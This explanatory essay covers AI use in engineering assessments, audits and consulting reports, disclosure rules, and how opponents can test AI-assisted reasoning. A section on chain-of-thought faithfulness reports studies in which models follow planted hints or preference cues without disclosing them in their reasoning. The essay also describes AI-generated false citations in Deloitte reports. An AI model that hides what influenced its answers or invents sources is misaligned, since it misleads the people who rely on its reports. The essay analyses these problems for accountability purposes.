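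Suppose a warehouse owner wants solar panels on his flat roof and hires the engineer from the car park case to assess whether the roof can carry them. She gives an AI tool the address and drawings, and lets it choose the loads. Each beam supports 30 square metres of roof. The tool allows 0.08 tonnes per square metre for the roof itself, 0.02 for the panels and 0.06 for snow, which makes 4.8 tonnes per beam. A beam can carry 5.5 tonnes, so she reports that the roof is strong enough.

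But a taller building stands next door, and the wind piles snow against its wall. A realistic snow figure for the beams beside that wall would be 0.11. The load is then 6.3 tonnes, and those beams could fail in a bad winter.

If her firm follows the RICS standard, the owner learns in advance that AI will help choose the loads. He runs a warehouse and doesn't know whether this is unusual, so he signs. The notice would be much more useful to a client with its own engineers, who could ask for the load figures and check them.

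The written decision about reliability may help this owner more than the notice does. If the engineer has to write "the snow figure assumes an open site", she may well check whether the site is open. But she could also write "loads consistent with normal practice" without checking, and the owner would be unlikely to spot the difference.

In North Carolina the engineer doesn't have to tell the owner anything, but she must be able to reproduce the result. If she repeats the sum with the tool's figures, she will get 4.8 tonnes again and miss the problem, which she would find by working out the loads herself from the building code and a site visit. The guidelines require her to control every aspect of the work, including the data, so she should work out the loads herself, although nobody will know if she doesn't.

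The argument against disclosing AI use is that one engineer or surveyor is fully responsible for the work, so she has every reason to check it and can't blame the software. Without a notice, the client also doesn't have to interpret something he can't evaluate. As more engineering software gains AI features, notices could become so routine that clients stop reading them.

This argument depends on the engineer suspecting that the tool might be wrong, since liability puts little pressure on someone who trusts it completely. Liability also compensates people only after the roof has failed, and often only up to what her insurance pays. *AI and Consulting Engineering Practice*, from the consulting engineers' association ACEC-Canada, reported that professional liability policies contained no AI exclusion, though insurers were watching for new risks. If insurers add one, a client who doesn't know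 the engineer used AI won't know to ask whether the work is covered.

Requiring the engineer to calculate the loads independently probably protects the roof better than requiring notice to the client that AI was used. Notice takes little effort and gives the client a chance to object, but it can't replace the calculation. There is no good reason for a regulator to require only one of them.

### Who finds out later?

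Two years later, the owner sells the warehouse and gives the buyer the engineer's report. Where the engineer had to record her use of AI determines what the buyer can learn about it.

| Rules | What the client learns | What the report must mention | What records should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS | When and why the surveyor will use AI; more on request | Nothing specific about AI | AI register and decisions about reliability |
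| British Columbia | The risks, if the engineer chooses to share them | Nothing specific about AI | AI-generated results and design decisions, for at least ten years |
| North Carolina | Nothing specific about AI | Nothing specific about AI | Inputs, outputs, methods and checks |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | That AI materially influenced the work | Tools, sources and verification steps | Tools and versions, their role and the checks |

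Under the RICS standard, the notice of AI use is in the terms of engagement, which the seller may never pass on to the buyer. The buyer is not the surveyor's client, so he can't count on the surveyor for an explanation either. A building official who receives the report is in much the same position. Only in Newfoundland and Labrador would both of them find the AI mentioned in the report itself.

A licensing body can demand the engineer's records, but usually only after someone complains. The owner might complain if he remembers the notice, but the buyer would need some other reason to be suspicious, such as a sagging beam.

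If the roof collapses and the buyer sues, he can seek the records through ordinary discovery. The engineer wrote her report for a client, not for a court, so rules like Ireland's HC142 don't require her to disclose that she used AI, and in an American federal court she could not rely on Rule 26's protection for drafts of expert reports. The buyer might therefore get her prompts and drafts more easily than those of an expert hired for the lawsuit, if she kept them and he asks for them.

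Telling a client about AI use also does little to help the opposing party in litigation. If the car park engineer worked for a RICS-regulated firm, she would have to tell the owner that AI was searching his documents. The standard doesn't require her or the owner to tell the builder, and the owner has an obvious reason not to.

An expert witness can pass on another engineer's AI-chosen figures without knowing it. Suppose the warehouse seller's expert takes the snow load from the old report and does everything else by hand. He can honestly declare that he used no AI. He will cite the report, but unless its author mentioned the AI in it, neither he nor the buyer's lawyers will know that a model chose the number his opinion depends on.

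## What must auditors and consultants disclose about AI?

As of early December 2026, no American, British or international auditing standard requires auditors to tell investors that they used AI. Auditors must keep a detailed private record of their work, and British guidance explains what that record should include about AI. Consultants often have no equivalent duty. Unless the contract or a professional body requires disclosure, a consulting firm can give a government a report without mentioning AI, as Deloitte did in Australia in 2025.

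### A short opinion and a long file

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside audit firm checks them. Investors read the auditor's opinion, which is a few pages long and states whether the accounts give a fair picture of the business. The auditor keeps the supporting evidence in working papers, which investors normally don't see. These include letters from banks, extracts from contracts and notes of who checked what.

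Because companies pay their own auditors, someone else has to check the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress set up, inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does similar work. Its annual review combines inspections of individual audit files with an assessment of each firm's quality control systems (FRC, 2026).

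The American standard on audit documentation, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, requires the file to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, when, how extensively and with what results. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An amended version of the standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, includes the experienced-auditor test. The international standard, ISA 230, has nearly the same test and also covers the auditor's significant judgements.

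Several other rules in the American standard would be useful when auditors use AI. The file must include information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion on a significant matter. The team has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the file, and after that may add to it but not delete anything. The firm must keep the file for seven years. If the file doesn't show that the team did some piece of work, an oral explanation is not enough to prove it, whereas an expert witness with poor notes can try to explain her work when she testifies.

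### When AI chooses the transactions

Suppose a retailer makes 400,000 journal entries in a year, each recording an amount in its accounts. The auditor can't investigate them all. Traditionally, she would use rules to pick out suspicious entries, such as those made at midnight or for round amounts. She now also uses an AI tool that scores every entry by how unusual it looks. The tool flags 60 entries, and she investigates them and finds nothing wrong.

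Every shop has been recording its monthly repair bill of about £2,000 as an improvement to the building. Repairs reduce this year's profit, but the retailer can spread the cost of an improvement over many years. The tool flags none of these 3,600 entries, worth £7.2 million in total, because they are too common to register as unusual.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) works through an example of this kind of tool and points out the same weakness. Its imaginary audit firm compensates by running the AI alongside traditional rules, including one that flags combinations of accounts its specialists consider odd. A rule that flagged repairs recorded as buildings would catch the retailer's entries.

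In the FRC's example, the tool also flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the amounts are correct, which suggests that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the strange ones. The team investigates those too and finds that someone recorded the wrong description for genuine transactions. The team could work this out only because the tool showed which features made each entry stand out. The FRC accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations of this sort.

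AS 1215 lets an auditor identify the items she inspected by recording their source and how she selected them, for example every cheque over $10,000 from the October payments, or every 40th invoice starting with number 452. Another auditor could repeat either selection by hand. But if she chose the 60 entries that a model scored highest, he would need the same data, settings and version of the model to repeat the selection. She could list the 60 entry numbers instead, but that alone would arguably fail the experienced-auditor test because it doesn't explain why she didn't select the other 399,940.

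The FRC's guidance fills much of this gap, although it is not binding. For a tool that performs audit procedures, the file might include:

- what the tool does and how it contributes to the evidence
- its version, any changes the team made to its configuration, and the data or prompts the team put in
- why the team considered it suitable for this audit
- how the team used the output.

The firm keeps a central record of how it chose, trained and tested the model. If it bought the tool and can't get all this from the vendor, it can rely on an independent assurance report instead. Together, the two records cover the third level of disclosure and part of the fourth. That is far more than an Irish expert has to declare, but only people with access to the records benefit.

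The guidance is weaker on repeated runs. Suppose the retailer's auditor tries a low threshold that flags 900 entries, then a higher one that flags 200, then settles on one that flags 60. The FRC leaves it to her judgement whether to document every run or only the last. An American auditor would have to document any run that turned up evidence against her conclusion. It is less clear whether she would have to document a run that only flagged more entries than she had time to investigate, but an inspector would probably want to see it.

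The FRC also separates tools that perform audit procedures from those that help in other ways, such as drafting a working paper. The team may not need to record these other tools on the file, provided an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without knowing about them. The FRC worries that too much paperwork would take time away from the audit itself. This concern is reasonable for a chatbot that looks up the firm's own policies, but much less convincing for AI that drafts a sentence such as "management's explanation was reasonable", which a tired auditor could easily leave in. Unlike California's police, auditors are not expected to keep the AI's first draft.

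### Do the firms know whether their tools work?

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor the automated tools their auditors use. All six tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. But only two recorded a tool's limitations in its approval documents, and some older tools had never gone through formal approval.

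After releasing the tools, the firms mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. The firms generally relied on controls that blocked other software, rather than checking that teams used only approved, current versions.

A firm could therefore have good evidence that the retailer's tool worked as designed and almost none about how much fraud or error it missed on real audits. Those misses would be hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a company's accounts. But a firm could plant known errors in a copy of last year's data and count how many the tool flags. It could also compare the tool's results with problems found later.

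The firms answered the FRC's questions in 2024, when they used generative AI only for things like chatbots and productivity, so the findings are old for this field. The firms were already planning to change how they approve AI, and the FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible.

### What regulators added in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on agents, which can carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. By then firms were using much more than chatbots. A factsheet for the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* lists current and potential uses that include matching documents to samples, classifying contracts and having agents carry out some audit procedures. The firm and the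 partner in charge of the audit remain fully responsible for the audit's quality, whatever the tool does.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) groups the risks to an audit into three kinds. The output may be wrong, an auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's methods may fall short of auditing standards even when everyone follows them. For example, an auditor might misuse a tool's correct summary of the leases in a set of contracts by mistaking it for a summary of the whole contracts. The auditor would then not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

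One worked example is a tool that summarises board minutes. It splits the minutes into numbered passages and cites a passage for each point in its summary, which makes invented material less likely and easier to catch. The auditor still has to read the minutes herself. She records in the audit file that she used a generative AI tool to focus her review, and how its output affected her later work and conclusions. The fictional firm in the example considered a more complex tool that might have let auditors skip the reading, but doubted that current models would be reliable enough.

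More controversially, the guidance allows a firm to sometimes tolerate a higher risk of wrong output if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss something important. If 20 of a company's 2,000 contracts contain a hidden liability, an auditor who reads 60 contracts at random without error will find 0.6 of the liabilities on average. A tool that reads all 2,000 and misses one liability in ten will find 18. Requiring the tool to match the auditor's accuracy on each contract would therefore make the audit worse.

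This argument seems right, but it depends on knowing that the tool misses one in ten rather than nine in ten. If it missed nine in ten, it would still find more than she does, but the firm might wrongly conclude that the other 18 contracts were clean. The guidance encourages firms to monitor how tools perform and how this affects audit quality. The 2025 review found that firms were not formally doing this.

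That November, the FRC issued guidance on auditors sharing their AI tools' findings with the managers of companies they audit, or giving those managers access to the tools. Umesh (2026) describes it in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*. The FRC sees more risk to the auditor's independence when the work that produced the finding was not part of the audit. If the retailer's auditor used her tool to advise on cutting repair costs, for instance, she would be acting partly as its consultant. Managers who can run the tool themselves might also learn which entries it doesn't flag. An auditor may tell managers a good deal about her AI without having to tell shareholders anything.

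The United States has moved more slowly. As of October, the PCAOB had standard-setting projects on fraud, auditor independence and whether a company can stay in business, among others, but "data and technology" was only on its research agenda (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*). Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover computer analysis of electronic data in general, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments deal with the quality of the evidence and don't require any notice to investors.

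The American Institute of CPAs, the main professional body for US accountants, issued a practice aid in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid covers companies' use of AI in their accounts as well as auditors' own use, and in it the institute tells auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI. This matters because an auditor's AI may check numbers that the company's AI produced. The international board that writes ISA 230 has been working on its standards for audit evidence, partly because of new technology. In the meantime, ISA 230's experienced-auditor test applies to AI as it does to a spreadsheet.

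### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte also sells consulting, which audit inspectors don't normally check. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired it, for about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Automated welfare decisions were a sensitive subject in Australia because an earlier scheme, known as robodebt, had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

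The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that it credited a colleague, a professor of constitutional law, with a book Rudge had never heard of. The book did not exist, and Rudge found about 20 errors in all, including other invented works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment about robodebt. He told journalists, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported the story in August.

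A corrected version appeared in early October. It dropped the quotation and cut the list of references from 141 to 127. It also disclosed for the first time that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted on its Microsoft cloud service. The tool had helped the team check whether the welfare system's computer code matched its requirements. The recommendations did not change. Deloitte repaid less than A$100,000, the final instalment of its fee.

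This disclosure reached the second level because it named the tool and the task, but it didn't explain the errors. Using a tool to compare code with requirements would not obviously produce a reference to a nonexistent book on constitutional law. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had caused the false references, so readers could not tell whether the team had also used AI for something else. The prompts and outputs might have shown this, and the department was unusually well placed to look for them because it hosted the tool.

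The department maintained the substance of the review was sound. Rudge argued nobody could trust the recommendations when their foundations were flawed. Both have a point. Advice about computer code can be right even if the book cited to support it doesn't exist. But readers relied on the references as evidence that somebody at Deloitte had studied the law, and for some of the legal discussion clearly nobody had.

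The affair increased pressure on Australian departments to put AI terms into their consulting contracts. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises them on buying technology, publishes model clauses for suppliers who use AI in their work. Broadly, these let a department require the supplier to say what AI it plans to use, get approval and keep records. They bind a supplier only if the department includes them in the contract. Even then, the supplier discloses its AI use to the department, not to the jobseekers or researchers who read the published report. In this case the department already owned the tool. A clause requiring the supplier to describe its AI use *in the report*, and to confirm that a named person had opened every source, would have helped those readers more.

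### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

A similar case came to light in Canada within weeks. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with shortages of nurses, doctors and other health workers, and released the 526-page report in May 2025. In November *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that it contained at least four false citations. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. The report used such citations to support claims about the costs and benefits of different ways to recruit and keep staff.

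Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations. It said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of research citations. That defence would work fairly well under a rule limited to AI-generated text, but the English proposal for experts would probably have required a declaration from the start. If a model supplies the study that makes a policy look affordable, it has influenced the advice, even if a consultant wrote every sentence.

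Engineers in the same province must now disclose AI use in their reports. Management consultants have no comparable regulator there, so the government would have to require disclosure in its contracts with them.

### Inspectors, opponents and other readers

In both Deloitte cases, outsiders found the errors without seeing internal records. False references are unusual in that anyone with a library catalogue can detect them. If the Australian team's tool had wrongly matched code to a legal requirement, Rudge could not have found that from the published report. An investor could not have spotted the retailer's misclassified repairs by reading the audit opinion either.

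| Who checks | What they can see | When they look | Why they would look for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit inspector | The audit file and the firm's central records | After the opinion, for a selection of audits | It is the inspector's job |
| Investor suing an auditor | Working papers, if the case reaches discovery | After losing money, often years later | To win damages |
| Opponent of an expert witness | The report, and in some courts the prompts | Before or during the trial | To win the case |
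| Government that hired a consultant | The report, and any records the contract covers | Usually on delivery | To get sound advice, though finding errors may embarrass it |
| Member of the public | The published report | If someone happens to be interested | Expertise, curiosity or a grievance |

Inspectors have the best access and can compare audits. If the same tool overlooks the same kind of entry at five retailers, an inspector might notice, whereas each retailer's investors would see only their own loss. Inspectors can also demand the audit firm's own test results, which expert declarations don't have to include.

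Inspectors see only a fraction of audits, and see them late. DataSnipper, a company that sells software to auditors, says inspections have not yet caught up with AI on audit files because they lag by about a year and because early generative AI mostly helped with productivity. The FRC plans to review generative AI at the eight largest British audit firms.

An inspector asks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for the opinion and documented it properly. The retailer's file might pass, since it names the tool, gives the version and shows careful work on all 60 flagged entries. An opposing accountant, working for angry investors, would instead start from the missing £7.2 million and work backwards to find out why nobody had noticed. She has one case and a strong financial reason to keep looking, so she is more likely than the inspector to find this error, but also more likely to exaggerate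 it.

But she may never get the file. Investors suing under American securities law normally can't obtain discovery until their claim has survived a motion to dismiss, so they have to describe what went wrong before they can see the working papers. The builder in the car park case gets the engineer's report without first having to survive such a motion.

Requiring auditors to mention AI in their opinions probably wouldn't help much. Large firms already use it widely, so most opinions would soon carry the same sentence, and the retailer's investors would learn nothing from it about repairs. The better audience is the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit on shareholders' behalf, because its members know the business and can question the auditor before she signs. If she told them that the tool finds only entries that differ from the rest, one of them might well ask about an error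 that every shop was making. The PCAOB's research agenda includes communications with audit committees, which would be a sensible place to start.

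## What does an opposing party need in order to contest AI-assisted reasoning?

An opponent usually needs the material the model worked from, its output and whatever the expert changed afterwards. The product's name helps little by itself, and the model's explanation of its own answer can mislead. Which other records are useful depends on the task. In the car park case, the builder should ask for different records if AI searched the owner's files than if it polished the wording of section 4.

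### Which records expose which errors

A complete log would include every prompt, even the ones the engineer abandoned, along with the outputs, the settings and the model version. It would also include the system instructions, which are standing text that the software's maker or the engineer's firm places ahead of every prompt, often where the user can't see it. The log would not include the source documents, the engineer's edits or any tests of accuracy.

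Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* advises lawyers to ask focused questions instead of demanding everything: which tool and version the expert's team used, who operated it, what they used it for, what information they gave it, how they reviewed the results, and which records still exist. These questions are a sensible start, but different kinds of error show up in different records.

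**Finding documents.** The builder can discover that the search missed the resurfacing contract only by comparing the results with the whole collection. He may then find the reason in the prompt, since "find documents about structural loads" is a poor way to search for a paving contract, or in the settings, for example if the tool returned only the 500 best matches.

Abandoned prompts matter a great deal. Suppose the engineer first asked for anything about work on the top deck, got 9,000 documents including the contract, and narrowed the search because she had only a week. That would be more damaging than a badly worded prompt, and the final prompt wouldn't reveal it. The Academy of Experts advises recording prompts for high-risk uses but rates sorting files on a discovery platform as low risk, so an expert could follow its advice and still have no record of the search.

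To contest an AI summary of the 300-page maintenance file, the builder needs the summary, the file, and a statement from the engineer of which parts of her report rest on the summary. If the summary has "approved" where the file has "approved subject to a load check", he has found the error. He doesn't need the model version or a study showing that the tool summarises well on average, because he can check this summary directly.

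**Calculating.** If AI wrote a script, the builder needs the script, the inputs and the source of each input. Anyone can run the script and get 54.4 tonnes, so the prompt and model version hardly matter. The list of inputs is the most useful record because it includes the slab, the snow and the cars but not the asphalt, an omission another engineer might well notice. If the model produced the figure without a script, the builder needs the prompt and output, and should have his own engineer work out the load independently.

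When an AI drafts an engineer's report, the opposing party needs the engineer's notes, the AI's first version and the signed text. If the notes have "possibly" and both later versions have "probably", the AI introduced the stronger word and the engineer kept it. The opposing party needs both the notes and the AI's version to establish this, and tests of the AI's accuracy can't replace them. If an American court lets the engineer withhold the AI's version as a draft, the opposing party will have to question her about her reasons for "probably".

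To check the conclusion, the builder needs the whole conversation, a list of the files the model had, and the number of attempts. The model's agreement is weak evidence if the engineer began with "I think the concrete was weak. Am I right?" It is even weaker if she asked five times and kept the answer she liked, and a log of only that attempt would not show the other four. If the model agrees with her half the time, the chance of at least one agreement in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

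System instructions can affect all five uses. If the engineer's firm has instructed its software to "identify evidence that supports the client's case", every search and summary may favor the owner, even though her prompts look neutral.

### How much did the search miss?

Suppose the owner's collection contains 100,000 documents and the AI tool flags 3,000 of them as relevant. Someone reads all 3,000 and finds that 1,200 are relevant. The tool's precision, the share of flagged documents that are relevant, is therefore 40%. The irrelevant documents waste some of the engineer's reading time but don't bias her opinion.

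To avoid reading all of the other 97,000 documents, the builder's team reads a random sample of 1,000 and finds that eight are relevant.

- Miss rate in the sample: 8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8%
- Relevant documents missed: 0.008 × 97,000 = 776
- Recall: 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 776) = 61%

Eight is a small number, and another random sample might have contained five or twelve. The standard exact method, Clopper–Pearson, gives a 95% range for the true miss rate. The lower end is 0.35%, the rate at which a sample of 1,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing eight or more relevant documents. The upper end is 1.57%, the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of containing eight or fewer. At those rates, the search missed between about 340 and 1,520 relevant documents, so its recall was between 44% (1,200 ÷ 2,720) and 78% (1,200 ÷ 1,540).

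A larger sample narrows the range. With 32 relevant documents in a sample of 4,000, the estimate would still be 61%, but the range would be roughly 52% to 69%. Both ranges depend on the readers recognising every relevant document in the sample. If the original sample contained ten relevant documents and the readers overlooked two, recall is about 55% rather than 61%.

The builder can do this only if he has both the flagged list and the full collection.

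| What the builder has | What he can estimate | What he can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only the documents cited in the report | Nothing about the search | Precision or recall |
| The 3,000 flagged documents | Precision | How many relevant documents the search missed |
| The full collection, but no flagged list | The total number of relevant documents | How many of them the search found |
| Both | Precision and recall | Which particular documents the search missed, without reading or searching the rest |

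The last row matters to the builder because he needs one particular contract, and a random sample of 1,000 from 97,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including it. The sample shows that the search missed relevant documents, but to find the contract he has to search the rejected documents for "asphalt" and "resurfacing" himself.

Whether 61% recall is good enough depends on the opinion. Low recall matters most if the engineer writes that nothing in the file suggests extra weight. If there are three documents about the asphalt, they probably use similar words, so a prompt that misses one may well miss them all. If she instead had an independent 39% chance of missing each document, she would miss all three only 6% of the time.

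Lawyers have made this kind of disclosure before. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an employment case with about three million emails, a federal judge in New York approved software that learned from lawyers' choices which documents were relevant. The plan included reading a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had rejected. The employer also agreed to show the other side the documents used to train the software, including irrelevant ones.

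In the price-fixing case *In re Broiler Chicken* (2018), a court order set out a validation test that sampled both accepted and rejected documents. The person rereading them didn't know their original classifications. The order treated recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not as proof of one.

Those tests dealt with the documents one side hands to the other, but the same arithmetic applies to an expert's search. The case for testing an expert's search seems at least as strong, because an expert may make a claim about what the whole collection shows, while a lawyer who produces documents does not.

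### Running the prompt again

Suppose the builder gets the engineer's prompt, runs it and receives a different list of documents. He says her method is unreliable, but she runs the prompt again and gets her original list. Neither has shown much, because the same prompt can produce different outputs for several reasons.

One source of variation between runs is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, p = exp(z/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z/T) over all possible tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "probably" has a 60% chance and "possibly" 40% when T is 1. Two runs will choose the same word only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Lowering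 T to 0.5 raises the chance of "probably" to 69%. At zero, the software in theory always takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found low consistency when small models answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer twice, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on the hardware and on how many users' requests they process together. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

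*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 hardware and software configurations, which users often can't control, and found that outputs changed even without random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several kinds of chip and found it negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rerunning a prompt will therefore usually reproduce the same text if the model assigns each word a probability close to 1, but may not if it assigns similar probabilities to, for example, "possibly" and "probably".

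The product may also have changed since the expert used it. Suppliers retire models and update their system instructions, and a tool that searches the web will find different pages next year. The Academy tells experts to use the latest version of any tool, which is good for accuracy but makes the work harder to replicate. An engineer who updates her software halfway through a case should at least record the date of the update.

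A fair replication test would therefore look something like this:

1. Both sides use the engineer's model version, system instructions, settings and documents, with saved copies of any web pages.
2. Before running anything, they agree which result matters. "Does the list include the resurfacing contract?" is a good choice, and "Is the list identical?" is a poor one.
3. They fix the number of runs in advance, say 20, and report all of them.
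4. They repeat the test with small changes of wording that shouldn't affect the answer.

If the contract appears in none of the 20 runs, the prompt probably finds it less than 14% of the time. (At a rate of 14%, the chance of 20 straight misses is about 5%, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.) If it appears in 11 runs, the engineer had about an even chance of seeing it in a single run, and she should have run the search more than once. If the supplier has retired the model, the builder has to rely on the saved output and the source documents, because running the prompt on the model's successor would test only the successor.

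The load script gives 54.4 tonnes every time, but repeating a result doesn't show that it is right. Two summaries of the maintenance file can differ in every sentence and both be accurate, so the builder would learn more from reading the file than from summarising it again.

### Why the model's explanation isn't a record of its reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that this text leaves out things that changed the answer, though it may be accurate in a given case. If the engineer attached it to her report, it would look a lot like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

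*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. There were six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded using hints. The models came to use hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

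Those models are now old. Young repeated the design with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 70% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly double its earlier result, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention. A different scoring method raised the overall rate to 83%, so these rates are not fixed properties of the models.

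Young also found that the reasoning mentioned a supposed professor's opinion in only 54% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer. An engineer who pastes in her lawyer's letter saying the concrete was weak gives the model a similar cue. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords, and found that about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. If the engineer saves only the answer, she may lose the more informative part, so the log should include the reasoning wherever the tool shows it.

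Newer work suggests that the problem is worse when the influence comes from a document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with a clue to the user's preference. The identically worded clue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email chain. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models recorded a decision to do so less often when the clue came from a tool.

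Telling the models to attribute everything to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four, and some of the narrowing happened because the models became less open about clues in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues then had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether each answer had followed a preference. Without the reasoning, it would rank an answer that had above one that hadn't about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the reasoning raised that figure by one or two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when a tool had returned the clue.

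In the car park case, the owner's files might be full of emails complaining about the builder's cheap concrete. A model that reads those emails may lean toward blaming the concrete without mentioning the emails in its reasoning. The builder would learn more from a list of the documents the model read than from the model's explanation.

These experiments use quiz questions and planted hints, which are not much like a structural investigation. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Models that reason at length were more faithful, though not perfectly so. One sign of unfaithfulness was that a model changed its argument to justify giving the same answer to two contradictory questions.

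The written reasoning is still useful. If it shows 0.85 multiplied by 64, the builder can check the arithmetic and ask why the calculation leaves out the asphalt. He should treat the reasoning as claims to check, not as a reliable account of what happened inside the model. The same applies to any reason the chatbot later gives for skipping the contract.

### What the DNA software cases add

Criminal courts have already argued over how a defendant can challenge a conclusion that no human can reproduce by hand. A swab from a gun may carry several people's DNA, too faint or mixed for ordinary analysis. Probabilistic genotyping software simulates many possible combinations and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did.

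After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, the program TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for its source code. Mark Perlin, co-founder of its maker, Cybergenetics, replied that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The company at first offered a supervised inspection under video surveillance. The defence expert could have taken only handwritten notes and could not have run the code, and any breach would have brought an automatic $1 million fine.

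The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), held that a defendant who shows a particular need can get the code under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. Judges weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's property, and anything else unusual about the case. Pickett met this test and was also entitled to records of design, testing, bug reports and changes.

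The judges relied heavily on what had happened with other programs. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool had passed validation studies, but reviewers who got its code found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without telling the user. The evidence about STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, was weaker. The court cited a coding error that reportedly affected 60 cases, but conceded that testing had revealed STRmix's errors before anyone found them by reading the code. STRmix (2021) also disputed some of what outside groups had told the court about the program. Prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that the decision relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021).

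Other courts split. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered prosecutors to hand over TrueAllele's code a few weeks after the New Jersey ruling. In 2022 the New York Court of Appeals held in *People v Wakefield* that a court could accept TrueAllele without the code. The court reasoned that studies on known DNA samples had shown the program to be accurate, and that its developer's involvement in many of them did not rule out general acceptance. Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed on this point because outsiders had not been able to examine how the program worked. New York Appellate Digest (2022) noted that the ruling left open whether a future defendant could get the code under a protective order.

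An expert who is given access to software may also be unable to run it. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a defence expert had three days with STRmix's code but couldn't build a running copy, so he couldn't confirm that he had reviewed the version used in the case. The judge gave the expert's opinions minimal weight, partly because the judge found that he had not asked the developers for help or told the court about the problem. Another defence expert had trouble with a later version but solved the problem after contacting the developers. The judge admitted the STRmix evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument.

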